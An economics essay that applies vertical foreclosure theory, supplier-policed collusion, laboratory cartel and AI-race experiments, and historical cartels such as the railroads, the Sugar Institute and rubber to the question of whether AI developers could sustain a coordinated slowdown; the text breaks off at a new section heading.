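*Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) showed that a supplier can raise a downstream firm's costs by refusing to sell to it, even if the supplier has a competitor. In the paper's model, two suppliers sell to two downstream firms, and one supplier merges with one of its customers. The merged firm stops selling to the other downstream firm, which then depends on the remaining supplier and has to pay more. The merged firm can't push the price up too far, because the firm it cut off could merge with the remaining supplier.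 Critics objected that once the price had risen, the merged firm would be tempted to start selling again, so the result holds only if it can commit not to.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. In 2006 Rey and Tirole knew of only a few empirical tests. One found that cable television companies that owned channels excluded rival channels. Another found that the share price of Guinness, a brewer that did not own pubs, rose when the British authorities moved against brewers that did, which suggests investors thought those brewers had been holding Guinness back. But when US Steel took over a huge supply of cheap iron ore in 1905 and 1906, its railway customers seem to have benefited, which suggests greater efficiency. A later study disputed that interpretation.

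Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, applies the theory to companies that sell access to AI models. In his model, one provider serves independent application developers and also runs an application of its own. It can give rivals slower responses, tighter usage limits or fewer features. Doing so wins customers for its own application but loses access fees when rivals leave. The provider gives its rivals worse service than it gives itself if:

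α × m × s₀ × (1 − s₀ + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the value of the customers the provider wins, where α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the underlying model, m is the provider's profit margin on its own application, s₀ is that application's market share, and s is each rival's market share. The right side is the revenue the provider loses, where p is the access fee, ρ is the probability that a rival stays in the market, η measures how strongly that probability responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality that rivals receive.

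A provider's incentive to discriminate grows with its own downstream profits and shrinks with its income from selling access. Besanson finds almost no such incentive in Anthropic's consumer business, because about 80% of its revenue comes from business customers and developers. He puts Google at the other extreme, with an estimated quality gap of 0.27 on a scale from zero to one. His own formula and baseline values allow a gap of at most about 0.08 for Google, so that estimate deserves little weight. The direction of his results is more reliable than their size. He also assumes a single provider, and notes that software for switching applications between models would weaken the incentive.

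A cloud company that trains its own models and rents capacity to competing developers would face the same trade-off. It would be a more credible enforcer of a slowdown if it earned much more from renting than from its own models.

Besanson adds the harder case of Anthropic, which in April 2026 limited access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about a dozen partners. Companies left out of such an arrangement can't match the partners by buying the ordinary model, so the provider and its partners gain an advantage until the provider releases the strong one. The restriction may still benefit the public if the model is dangerous. An integrated supplier could give the same safety reason for slowing its rivals during a coordinated slowdown, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was its real reason.

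### When there are several suppliers

A cut-off works only if every supplier takes part. A developer that could earn 6 per period with chips and nothing without them would pay almost 6 per period to a supplier willing to break the cut-off. While the other developers were still holding back, it could pay up to 18. So suppliers that want to enforce a slowdown must also keep one another from breaking the cut-off.

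In *Do Vertical Mergers Facilitate Upstream Collusion?*, Nocke and White (2005) analyse collusion among suppliers that sell the same product to competing firms. Suppose three chip makers supply four developers and collude to limit sales, sharing a profit of 100 per period equally. A chip maker that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 100 for one period. The critical discount factor, the lowest at which the chip makers can sustain collusion, is 2/3, as for any three equal firms that compete on price.

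Now let one chip maker merge with one of the four developers. A rival chip maker that cheats can no longer sell to that developer, which prefers to get its chips at cost from its owner, so cheating brings in 75 instead of 100. Nocke and White call this the outlets effect. It makes the two independent chip makers more loyal. But the merged firm has become harder to punish, because its developer still makes a profit after the chip makers return to competition. This is the punishment effect. The two effects combine in a new critical discount factor:

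(M − 1) / [M + (Π − Nπ)/((N − 1)Π)]

M is the number of chip makers, Π is their joint profit, N is the number of developers and π is what each developer earns if the collusion collapses. With M = 3, N = 4, Π = 100 and π = 10, the result is 0.625, compared with 0.667 without a merger. To keep the merged firm colluding, the other two have to let it take about 44% of the joint profit instead of a third.

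Nocke and White prove that the first merger between a chip maker and a developer always helps chip makers collude if the developers compete with one another. Later mergers may not help, because a merged firm that cheats on the other chip makers can cut its own developer's prices at the same time. When the final products are nearly identical and developers compete on price, collusion is easiest if half of the suppliers are integrated. *Vertical Mergers and Coordinated Effects* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2022) argues more broadly that vertical mergers give colluding firms more scope to monitor, punish and exclude.

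Some vertical integration can therefore make suppliers' restraint in a slowdown more stable but less fair. Developers without their own chip maker would end up with less of the business and have more reason to leave the agreement or look for chips elsewhere.

### Developers who use a supplier as their referee

Developers could bring a supplier into their agreement instead of waiting for suppliers to act. Lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke cartel when competitors coordinate through a common supplier or customer. *Colluding through Suppliers* (Piccolo and Miklós-Thal, 2012) studies shops that can dictate terms to their suppliers. The shops collude more easily if they all agree to pay high wholesale prices and receive a fixed fee back from the supplier. Supermarkets often collect such fees, known as slotting fees, for shelf space.

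Suppose two shops can sell 100 units between them at a price of 1, and the goods cost nothing to make. Each earns 50 by keeping to the agreement and 100 by slightly undercutting the other, so the critical discount factor is 0.5. If each shop instead pays a wholesale price of 0.4 and receives a fixed fee of 20, a shop that complies still earns 50, with 30 from its 50 units and 20 from the fee. A shop that undercuts makes 60 on 100 units, or 80 with the fee. The critical discount factor falls to 30/80, or 0.375.

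Developers could copy this with a surcharge on computing power, refunded to everyone in equal lump sums. A developer that kept to the agreed pace would get back what it paid. If a secret training run cost 4 more in surcharges, the profit from defecting in the running example would fall from 18 to 14, and the critical discount factor would fall from 0.667 to 0.5.

This arrangement works only if everyone can see the contracts. *Colluding through Suppliers* (Piccolo, 2009), an earlier version of the analysis, found that the advantage disappears when contracts are private, because a shop can secretly negotiate a wholesale price of zero, which restores its full temptation to undercut its rival.

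A supplier's patience can partly substitute for that openness. In *Vertical Collusion* (Gilo and Yehezkel, 2019), two shops make secret offers to one supplier in every period. While the agreement lasts, the supplier receives a high wholesale price and pays part of it back in fees. If a shop asks for a cheaper contract to undercut the other, the supplier expects to sell less to the other shop and refuses unless the first shop compensates it. That compensation uses up the gain from cheating. When the shops sell identical goods, the agreement can hold even if all three firms are very impatient, although the supplier takes more of the profit as patience falls. If total profit is 100 and the supplier would earn nothing without the agreement, two shops with a discount factor of 0.4 earn 40 each and the supplier earns 20. At 0.25, the shops earn 25 each and the supplier earns 50.

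The supplier polices the agreement only because it would lose money if the agreement collapsed. Gilo and Yehezkel show that the scheme would fail if the shops carried on as before after one of them left the market. It also fails if other suppliers compete for the business, because a shop can collect its fee from the agreed supplier and secretly buy cheap goods from another. The scheme can still work despite this competition if both shops promise in each period to buy only from the same supplier, and that supplier can warn one shop when the other has not made the promise.

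AI developers could not easily make such a promise, since many use chips or clouds from several companies. A supplier acting as referee can't see what a developer gets from the others. The developers would also be paying the supplier to discipline them, and the money would ultimately come from their customers, so the arrangement would look to a court much like the cartels the theory describes.

### The case for concentration without vertical integration

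*Horizontal and Vertical Integration* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that AI is easiest to slow down when each layer of the supply chain has few companies and no company owns several layers. The essay imagines five companies, each the only one in its field. One makes graphics processors, one writes operating systems, one collects training data, one trains base models and one refines them. Any of the five could become alarmed and hold back the others, which have no other supplier or customer. None could stop development completely, because the rest could find ways around it. If one company owned all five businesses, there would be no race, but any slowdown would depend on that company's caution.

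The argument is that having several companies makes it more likely that at least one is cautious enough to act. If each of five companies has an independent 20% chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is about 67%. However, the companies' decisions may not be independent. They could share investors, and a government that wanted AI to move fast could pressure all five.

Successive monopolies also slow an industry, even if none of the firms cares about safety, because each adds its own markup. With the demand curve used for Ash, a single integrated firm sells 1/2. If each firm charges a simple price per unit, two successive monopolists sell 1/4 and five sell only 1/32. Firms can avoid this by paying each other fixed fees instead, and they have a strong incentive to, since the stacked markups reduce their joint profit.

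The theory of foreclosure supports the essay's distrust of vertical integration, since an independent supplier has no subsidiary to favour. But the essay's example has only one developer of base models, so the commitment problem does not arise. If four developers bought from the independent chip maker, it would be tempted to sell each of them extra chips in secret, and would need public contracts, a capacity limit or some other way to bind itself. Rey and Tirole also find that a monopolist that sells directly to final customers does not have this problem, because it knows how much it buys from each supplier. A single developer with many suppliers would therefore restrict its output more reliably than a single chip maker with many developers, but having a single developer would also remove the independent check that the essay wants.

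Nocke and White's result is harder to reconcile with the essay, because they find that when several suppliers have to act together, one vertical merger can help them keep restricting sales. But the suppliers in their model restrict sales for profit, and the merged firm's developer would gain ground on its rivals, so a slowdown might still work better without the merger.

One reader of the essay on LessWrong replied that the number of owners matters less than whether the supply chain, which runs from sand and energy to finished models, has a few points through which everything passes. On this view, a slowdown depends on controlling those points. The reader added that profits collect at the same points, so their owners will have the most money to resist regulation. The example of Ash supports this only in part. A company at such a point could profit from a cap that raised its prices, and might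 lobby for one. But it would lose all its revenue in a pause that stopped its sales, so the reader's prediction is probably right in that case.

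## Laboratory experiments on cartels and their suppliers

Whether a chip maker oversells depends on what its customers believe about one another's deals, and theory alone can't determine those beliefs. Economists therefore test models like these in laboratories, where participants, usually students, play the part of firms and are paid according to their profits. The experimenter can change one feature of the market, such as the number of firms, and keep everything else the same. In *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, a survey of such experiments, Landeo (2012) repeats the economist Charles Plott's argument that a theory that fails under these simple conditions is unlikely to hold in more complex ones. But a theory that passes may still fail outside the laboratory.

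Experiments also avoid a bias in historical studies of cartels. Fonseca and Normann (2012) point out in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* that historians can only study cartels that firms chose to form and that authorities then caught. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which firms may talk and reads everything they write.

### How many firms can hold back

In 2004 Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler compared markets of two, three, four and five firms that chose how much to produce and could not talk to each other. Pairs held back their output more than groups of four did, and markets with more than three firms rarely colluded. They summed this up as "two are few and four are many". *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other experiments in which smaller markets colluded more. In one of them, the difference between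 two and three firms was not statistically significant when the participants were managers instead of students.

Most of these markets last only a few dozen rounds, so larger groups may need more time to start colluding. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 rounds. Pairs of firms slowly moved towards collusion, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive. An unspoken agreement among four AI developers therefore looks unlikely, even if they have years to reach it.

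Fonseca and Normann measured how much talking helps firms collude. Their main comparison used six markets each of two, four, six and eight firms, and the whole study had 168 student participants. In every round each firm named a price from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price sold to all the customers. The firms could not communicate in the first half, but in the second half they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round. Each half lasted at least 20 rounds, and after that there was a 5/6 chance of another round each time.

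| Firms | Average price without talk | Average price with talk | Gain from talk | Price with talk, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 | 90.6 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 58.6 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 38.7 |

Groups of four firms gained the most from talking. Two firms got halfway to the monopoly price without talking, and eight found it hard to keep an agreement even when they could talk. Four large AI developers endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, but the matching number means little, because Fonseca and Normann warn against reading their results as exact thresholds, and the results for four firms varied widely from one market to another. A safer conclusion is that a handful of rivals have a lot to gain from talking, and that two might manage some restraint without it.

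The compliance condition predicted these results poorly. With a 5/6 chance of another round, the formula 1 − 1/n implies that up to six firms can collude but eight cannot. Yet four firms that could not talk barely raised the price above the competitive level, while eight firms that could talk averaged more than half the monopoly price. Patience seems to make an agreement possible but not to be enough to produce one. Talking can also help a group collude when the formula implies it is too large to do so, at least for a while, though the price in the eight-firm markets fell significantly over time.

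Broken agreements rarely recovered. In the four-firm markets, an agreement on the full price of 100 lasted 16 rounds on average, and in the eight-firm markets it lasted fewer than four. Once the price had dropped below 99, the chance that it would be back at 100 in the next round was 9% with four firms and 1% with eight, even though the firms could still talk. If AI developers behaved the same way, it would be much easier to prevent the first breach of a slowdown than to restore the slowdown afterwards.

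Firms that had been allowed to talk kept prices higher after they had to stop. Fonseca and Normann ran six more four-firm markets in which the firms could talk only in the first half. In the silent second half, the average price was 67. Practice doesn't explain this, because the average price in four-firm markets that stayed silent throughout rose only from 2.8 in the first half to 5.7 in the second. Prices did decline after the talking stopped, but temporarily allowing AI developers to discuss a slowdown might still have effects after the permission ends.

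The experiments are also relevant to the worry that developers would forgive a cheat too easily. Fonseca and Normann cite two experiments on whether a chance to renegotiate undermines cooperation. In one, firms agreed on high prices more often when they could renegotiate, and in the other, cooperation did not drop. Participants may punish out of anger even when it costs them money, or they may not think as far ahead as the theory assumes.

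At the end of every round, each participant in Fonseca and Normann's markets saw every firm's price, so cheating could be detected within one round. AI developers lack this advantage, because a secret training run could go unnoticed for months. The experiments don't show how well an agreement made by talking would survive that delay.

### What firms have to say to each other

Maximilian Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, used machine learning to analyse the messages firms sent each other in an experiment. He found that the messages raised prices only if they were very explicit about how the cartel planned to behave, and that they stopped raising prices when a firm openly distanced itself from the discussion. For AI developers, public endorsements of a slower pace would probably have little effect without a stated limit, a start date and a test of compliance. One developer's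 public refusal could also seriously weaken a joint slowdown.

The kind of information firms share also affects prices. Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, distinguish hard information, which others can verify, from soft information, which they must take on trust. Prices rose only slightly when firms shared hard information but substantially when they shared soft information. This is a problem for proposals that rely on developers exchanging verified records of their chip use. Such records would help catch cheating, but frank discussion of plans may do more to get an agreement started.

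Competition law makes that discussion risky. In *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, firms that faced sanctions for cartels were significantly less likely to write openly about fixing prices, and average prices were lower where the messages were less explicit. Sanctions seem to work partly by making firms speak vaguely. AI developers who feared prosecution would have the same reason to be vague about a slowdown.

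The sanctions in that experiment punished firms for colluding, whereas an AI slowdown would need an outsider that punishes firms for breaking their agreement. The closest laboratory evidence on this kind of punishment comes from markets with a supplier.

### A supplier who makes secret deals

The laboratory version of the supplier's commitment problem has one supplier and two competing retailers. The supplier offers each retailer a quantity at a fixed total price, and each retailer accepts or refuses. The three firms' joint profit peaks at 100, when the retailers sell two units in total. If the supplier can't commit to limiting its sales, theory predicts four units and a joint profit of 72.

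*Vertical Foreclosure in Experimental Markets* (Martin, Normann and Snyder, 2001) compared three versions of a market in which one supplier sells to two retailers. When the supplier made its offers in secret, it offered 3.64 units on average, and the industry earned about two thirds of the maximum profit. When the contracts were public, or the supplier owned one of the retailers, it restricted output to the monopoly level much more successfully. An integrated supplier also extracted more money from the independent retailer than a supplier with public contracts did. The experiment supports visible contracts as a way to enforce a slowdown. Common ownership of a chip maker and a developer could also limit sales, but it would disadvantage the developers left outside.

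Moellers, Normann and Snyder (2017), in *Communication in vertical markets*, repeated the secret version and got almost the same result. They also ran three versions in which the firms could talk before the supplier made its offers. In the first, the supplier talked privately with each retailer. In the second, all three firms talked in one open conversation, and in the third they could do either. The four versions had 285 participants in total. Contracts stayed secret and promises were not binding. The experimenters formed new groups at random in each of the 15 rounds, so nobody could build a reputation with the same partners.

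| Talk allowed | Units offered | Units sold | Industry profit | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.68 | 2.47 | 68.3 | 45.3 |
| Private | 2.98 | 2.49 | 82.5 | 51.1 |
| Either | 2.55 | 2.20 | 87.4 | 46.2 |
| Open | 2.41 | 2.05 | 89.5 | 42.5 |

Moellers and colleagues conclude that private talk partly solves the commitment problem, because the supplier offers less. But private talk did not change the quantity sold, which is what matters for a slowdown. Retailers who could not talk refused 30% of the offers, presumably because many suspected that their rival was getting a large offer too. Private talk made the offers smaller but also reassured the retailers, who accepted more of them. Only open talk brought sales down to about two units.

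The supplier earned less when it talked with all the retailers together than when it talked with them privately, because the retailers bargained harder in the open talks. A chip maker in the same position would probably prefer to deal with each developer separately, so the developers or a government would have to insist on open talks.

Retailers, not the supplier, caused some of the failures in these markets by trying to arrange exclusive deals to sell the whole industry's quantity. Nothing could enforce the exclusivity, so the market ended up with too many units. A developer that offered to buy a chip maker's entire reduced output could disrupt a slowdown in the same way, unless the chip maker's other contracts were visible.

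Normann (2011) ran an experiment with more than one supplier to test Ordover, Saloner and Salop's theory of mergers between a supplier and one of its customers. Contrary to what the theory's critics would have expected, markets with a merged firm were significantly less competitive than markets in which all the firms were separate. This result contradicts the standard prediction, which assumes that players never make mistakes, but fits a version in which players do make mistakes, though costly ones less often. A merger between a chip maker and a developer could therefore slow the developer's rivals even when another chip maker exists, but the merged developer itself would not have to slow down.

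A supplier that wanted to enforce a slowdown would also have to keep its customers from buying elsewhere. In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier studied an established seller that offers buyers exclusive contracts to keep out a competitor. When the seller had to offer all buyers the same terms, buyers who could talk to each other resisted better and got more generous terms. When the seller could offer different terms, communication among buyers made exclusion more common, and the seller more often won over some buyers at the expense of the rest. Secret offers made it harder for the seller to exclude the competitor profitably. A chip maker that wanted exclusive contracts to support a slowdown would therefore do better with open offers, though it might be tempted to give one developer special terms.

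### Races between two players

In a race, unlike in the price experiments, cheating can bring a lasting advantage. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players secretly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared it.

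The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In a typical nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would earn about 59 points each. If both always chose unsafe development and the maximum risk was 90%, each could expect about 7.

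A player could still gain by cheating a little. If one player raced in one round out of nine and the rival never did, the first would win the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10%, raising their expected earnings to about 99. The rival would see the move after that round, though, and could race once to draw level.

Participants often chose unsafe development, even when the maximum risk was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would race less at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A 10% treatment, added later, produced somewhat more racing than either. People's willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict how they played.

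In the main analysis, which was exploratory, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development roughly doubled if the rival had just done so. In the preregistered analysis, the estimated effect is less than half as large and just misses statistical significance. The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind causes racing, is weaker still. Being ahead made a player less likely to race if both players had just played safe, but this result is significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. For a player who had just raced, being ahead made racing again slightly more likely. The results fit the idea that developers copy a rival's breach, but they don't show that the laggard usually breaches first.

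Experiments with more than two human players would show whether larger groups race more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, instead had language models play the same race with up to five players. In two-player races, the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83% across models, compared with 56% for people. With three to five players, racing did not rise steadily with group size. With GPT-5-nano, the player in last place raced more than the leader, but the leader raced more when the instructions gave the players a preference for risk.

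Such simulations are poor evidence about how companies would behave. Pham and colleagues found that a small model recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may understand the game better, but each played in its own narrow style, while people's choices varied widely.

Even the race experiment with human players leaves out much of what makes a slowdown difficult. The largest bonus was £5, and Landeo reports mixed evidence on whether higher stakes change how people play. Neither player could build a lead too large for the other to close, and both saw every move after each round. The chance to gain a decisive lead or move in secret would make cheating more attractive, so restraint could be harder to maintain in a real race.

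The lack of any fear of catastrophe has the opposite effect. A setback in this race hurts only the player who suffers it, so a reckless rival can harm a careful player only by winning the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han want future experiments to add monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns. An experiment would also have to let one player's racing destroy both players' earnings to test whether shared danger makes rivals stop together.

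## Historical records of cartels that cheated, lasted or lost to outsiders

Real cartels have had to cope with secret cheating and with outsiders, sometimes for decades, whereas laboratory players see each other's moves every round and can't lose customers to anyone outside the game. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews a wide range of cartel studies. In the studies that cover many cartels at once, the average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, typically five or six. Many cartels broke up within a year, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

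### How long cartels last and why they end

Economists have sorted older international cartels by the cause of their collapse. Three of the samples in the review come from Paul Eckbo, James Griffin and Suslow herself:

| Sample | Cartels | Average life | Ended by cheating or disagreement | Ended by outsiders or substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, 1819–1964 | 23 | 3.8 years | 44% | 26% |
| Griffin, 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 years | 33% | 33% |
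| Suslow, 1920–1939 | 71 | 3.7 years | 24% | 16% |

Suslow's average cartel lifespan leaves out the cartels that the Second World War interrupted, and Griffin sometimes recorded several causes for one collapse. All three samples combine secret cheating with open quarrels over how to share the market. Levenstein and Suslow separated the two in case studies of fifty cartels in 19 industries. Entry by outsiders was the main cause of collapse in just over a third of the fifty and quarrels over terms in about a quarter, while secret cheating ended only three.

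These records may make cheating look less dangerous than it is, because successful cartels worked hard to prevent it through joint sales offices, audits and regular reports to one another. AI developers who agreed to slow down without such arrangements would face a risk of cheating that the longest-lasting cartels had controlled.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Nearly 80% ended when the authorities intervened. About one in six collapsed before any intervention because members cheated or outsiders grew, and cheating was the main cause in six cases.

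Prosecution often had an economic cause too. Since the 1990s, authorities have offered amnesty to the first member that confesses, so a firm that has lost interest in a cartel can report the other members. Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company already in trouble over vitamins, gave evidence about a cartel in methionine, a feed additive. Monsanto, a large producer, had refused to join, and by then the cartel had little effect on the price. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its cartel in another chemical, methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

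Levenstein and Suslow also found that these cartels were significantly less likely to collapse on their own in a given year if they had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short. A third of the cartels had such a rule, which usually required a firm that had sold too much to buy from one that had sold too little. A similar rule for AI developers might deduct any excess computing from a lab's next allowance.

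Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to collapse on their own. Retaliation may have been a symptom of deeper quarrels, but it did not save those cartels. Retaliation can also deter cheating only while members are able to carry it out. When the First World War cut German bromine producers off from export markets, the American company Dow began selling in regions that their agreement had reserved for the Germans. A developer with a decisive lead would be just as safe from retaliation.

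A cartel was also more likely to break up when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. This fits the theory that impatient firms cheat, because a firm close to bankruptcy can't wait for future profit. A developer that needs a new model to raise its next round of funding might be in a similar position.

Neither the number of members nor industry concentration had a significant effect on whether a cartel survived. Older results are mixed. In Richard Posner's sample of US prosecutions, 64% of cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. Other researchers found that cartels in concentrated industries lasted longer.

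This link is weaker than the theory and experiments suggest, but the samples make it hard to detect. In the later study, the four largest firms held 75% of the market on average, so there were few unconcentrated industries to compare. Large cartels usually had a trade association or a government to organise them, and firms in very concentrated industries may keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The records therefore suggest that an organisation with its own staff can make up for a cartel having more members, but they don't show that ten developers could restrain themselves as easily as four. A cartel's total market share matters more consistently. Three studies in the 2006 review found that cartels lasted longer when they controlled more of the market.

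### Cartels that the records miss

Most of these cartels are in the samples because somebody caught them. Suppose half of all cartels would last one year and half would last ten, and the authorities have a 10% chance of catching any cartel each year. They would catch 10% of the short-lived cartels and 65% of the long-lived ones, so about 87% of the cartels in court records would be long-lived. Levenstein and Suslow accept that their average duration may be too high for this reason.

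Other gaps have the opposite effect and make cartels look shorter-lived than they were. The best-hidden cartels may never reach a court, and a cartel that prosecutors ended in its seventh year might otherwise have lasted for fifteen. Prosecutors would not end a slowdown that governments permitted. By contrast, researchers who choose their own cases tend to pick industries with long or eventful histories, which helps explain why the cartels in the 19 case studies lasted 14 years on average, although the median is only six.

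These samples contain only firms that reached an agreement, so they don't show how often rivals tried and failed. They also measure how long agreements existed, and some remained formally in place while members ignored them. A six-month pause, such as the one the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023, is short compared with the life of an average cartel, but that comparison only helps once developers have signed an agreement and begun to comply.

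Firms that fail to cooperate at first can still form a lasting cartel. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a cartel in 1894. They formed a second one in 1906, with a stronger association, and it lasted fifty years.

### Price wars on the railroads

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, before the United States had a federal antitrust law. It allotted each railroad a share of the traffic. Its members published their agreement, but each set its own rates and could secretly undercut the others. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads switched between cooperation and price wars.

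A fall in the freight rate doesn't prove that a price war has begun. Ships on the Great Lakes took business from the railroads whenever the water was free of ice, and the railroads' costs also changed. Porter therefore estimated how demand for rail transport depended on the rate and on competition from the lakes, and how the rate depended on costs and volume. He also allowed for an extra markup that could switch on or off each week. If the railroads had always behaved in the same way, demand and costs would have explained the price movements without this markup, but Porter found that they did not.

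Porter estimated that the railroads charged about 66% more to carry grain in cooperative periods than in price wars, and carried about 33% less of it. Their revenue was therefore only about 11% higher (1.66 × 0.67 ≈ 1.11), but carrying less grain also lowered their costs.

Economists disagree about why the price wars began. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) found some support for Green and Porter's theory, in which firms start a price war because they can't tell cheating from bad luck. *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) traced the unstable periods to unexpected shocks in commodity markets rather than regular cycles in demand. Both results suggest that a joint slowdown would be most at risk after a surprise, such as a rival's unexpectedly strong model.

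Predictable changes weakened the cartel as well. According to *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, the railroads were more likely to lower their official rate as the reopening of the lakes approached. The paper also links rate cuts to the entry of new railroads. Cooperation is worth less when its members expect the rewards to shrink soon. A slowdown with a fixed end date might weaken in the same way as the date approached, which is a reason to tie its end to a condition such as a safety test.

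The railroads' Joint Executive Committee was the least stable cartel in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies, although economists have studied it more than any other.

### How sugar refiners handled suspected cheating

Fourteen refiners with nearly all the cane sugar capacity in the United States founded the Sugar Institute in December 1927. According to Genesove and Mullin's *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, the institute never fixed prices or set quotas. Instead, it made trade rules that exposed secret price cuts, and it kept those rules until the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal in 1936.

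A refiner could disguise a discount by, for example, invoicing good sugar as water-damaged, letting a customer pay late, or overpaying a trucker who then worked for the customer for free. The Institute therefore required refiners to report every sale of damaged sugar, and it banned quantity discounts and long-term contracts. It also refused to allow barge deliveries to large buyers in Buffalo, even though they offered to pay the higher railroad rate, because barges made it easier to hide a discount. Despite the cost of some of these rules, the refiners' margin rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds, which more than doubled it as a share of the price.

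Louis Placé, vice president of the refiner McCahan, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on the Institute's meetings in 1929 and 1930. They show that refiners usually argued about an accusation before anyone retaliated. In March 1929 the refiner American accused its rival Federal of cutting prices by loading barges without charge. Federal replied that it was selling "free on board", which it took to include loading. On another occasion, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a sale to a banned broker. Placé examined it and concluded that it only reflected how the refiner kept its books, and the Institute told the other members about the mistake.

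AI developers would need a similar procedure. A lab accused of exceeding a computing limit might say it was testing an old model, and inspectors would have to determine whether this was true before the lab's rivals responded.

When a refiner really had cheated, it typically confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, and then stopped. If it persisted, the others usually copied that violation and kept the remaining rules. For example, customers had to take delivery within 30 days, and each refiner reported how much sugar its customers had ordered but not yet received, so the others could see who was likely to miss the deadline and relax their own deadlines to match.

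The refiners threatened a broader response only in the South, where they broke many rules at once. The western refiner C&H threatened to demand that the Institute suspend its whole code in Texas. Another refiner, Savannah, considered resigning because of competition from Hershey, which refined sugar in Cuba. The Institute persuaded it to stay by letting members respond to Hershey's terms if they first announced the competitor and the territory. A slowdown agreement could include a similar exception, letting members respond to a named outsider if they notify the other members.

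Responding to a violation by copying it suits small, reversible breaches. A refiner that relaxed its delivery deadline to match a rival's could tighten it again the next month, and AI developers could likewise respond to a late report by submitting their own late. But copying a forbidden training run would end the slowdown.

### Outsiders that grow while members hold back

The Institute's higher margins also attracted foreign sugar. Imported refined sugar supplied less than half a percent of American consumption before 1928, 6% in the Institute's first year and almost 15% in 1933. Congress then limited imports by law. Outsiders grew much faster in the market for vitamin B6, where the Chinese share of world sales rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, according to Levenstein and Suslow. By the first half of 1994, the cartel's members had decided their agreement was no longer worth keeping.

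Outsiders can offset a cartel's output cut even if they produce less than it does. If members produce 70% of the world's output and cut their production by a fifth, world supply falls by 14%. Outsiders, who produce the other 30%, need to raise their output by just under half to replace the lost supply.

The Stevenson scheme shows how a cartel's high price can encourage outsiders to expand. From 1922 to 1928, Britain restricted rubber exports from its colonies in Malaya and Ceylon. The Dutch East Indies, the other large producer, stayed out and expanded. The rubber cartel had the highest markup in Griffin's sample, at 400% over marginal cost, compared with an average of 45%. The high price also gave manufacturers a reason to use less new rubber, and Griffin lists technological change as decisive in ending the cartel. When Britain gave up the scheme, it had a smaller share of the market than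 at the start.

Developers outside a slowdown would also gain from the members' restraint, but they could do more damage than the Dutch planters did. A small outsider has little effect on rubber supply, which is the sum of what everyone produces. But the most capable developer sets the frontier of AI, so a single outsider that reaches it can defeat the purpose of the slowdown.

A lost lead in AI is also harder to recover than a lost share of the rubber market. The British planters still had their trees when the restrictions ended, so they could increase production and compete on price, but developers that had fallen behind might never catch up.

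The developers would have one advantage over the British planters. Dutch growers needed nothing from the British, but an outside developer may depend on the members' published research or, as in China, on access to foreign chips. Cartels have used such dependence before. In Levenstein and Suslow's later study, 36% of the cartels tried to exclude outsiders, for example by refusing to license technology, and these cartels were somewhat less likely to break up.

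How long members could safely slow down would depend on their lead and on the outsider's speed. An outsider that is 12 months behind and continues at full speed would catch up in 12 months if the members stopped and in 24 if they went at half speed. If losing access to the members' ideas or to chips slowed the outsider to three quarters of full speed, it would need 48 months to catch members going at half speed.

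## Historical cases of restraint policed by a supplier, a customer or a state

Most of the cartels in the historical records policed themselves, through an association or by retaliating against members who cheated. In a few industries, a large customer, a supplier or a government policed the cartel. AI developers would rely on a similar outsider if they wanted a chip maker, a cloud company or a state to hold them to a slowdown.

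### Standard Oil and the railroads

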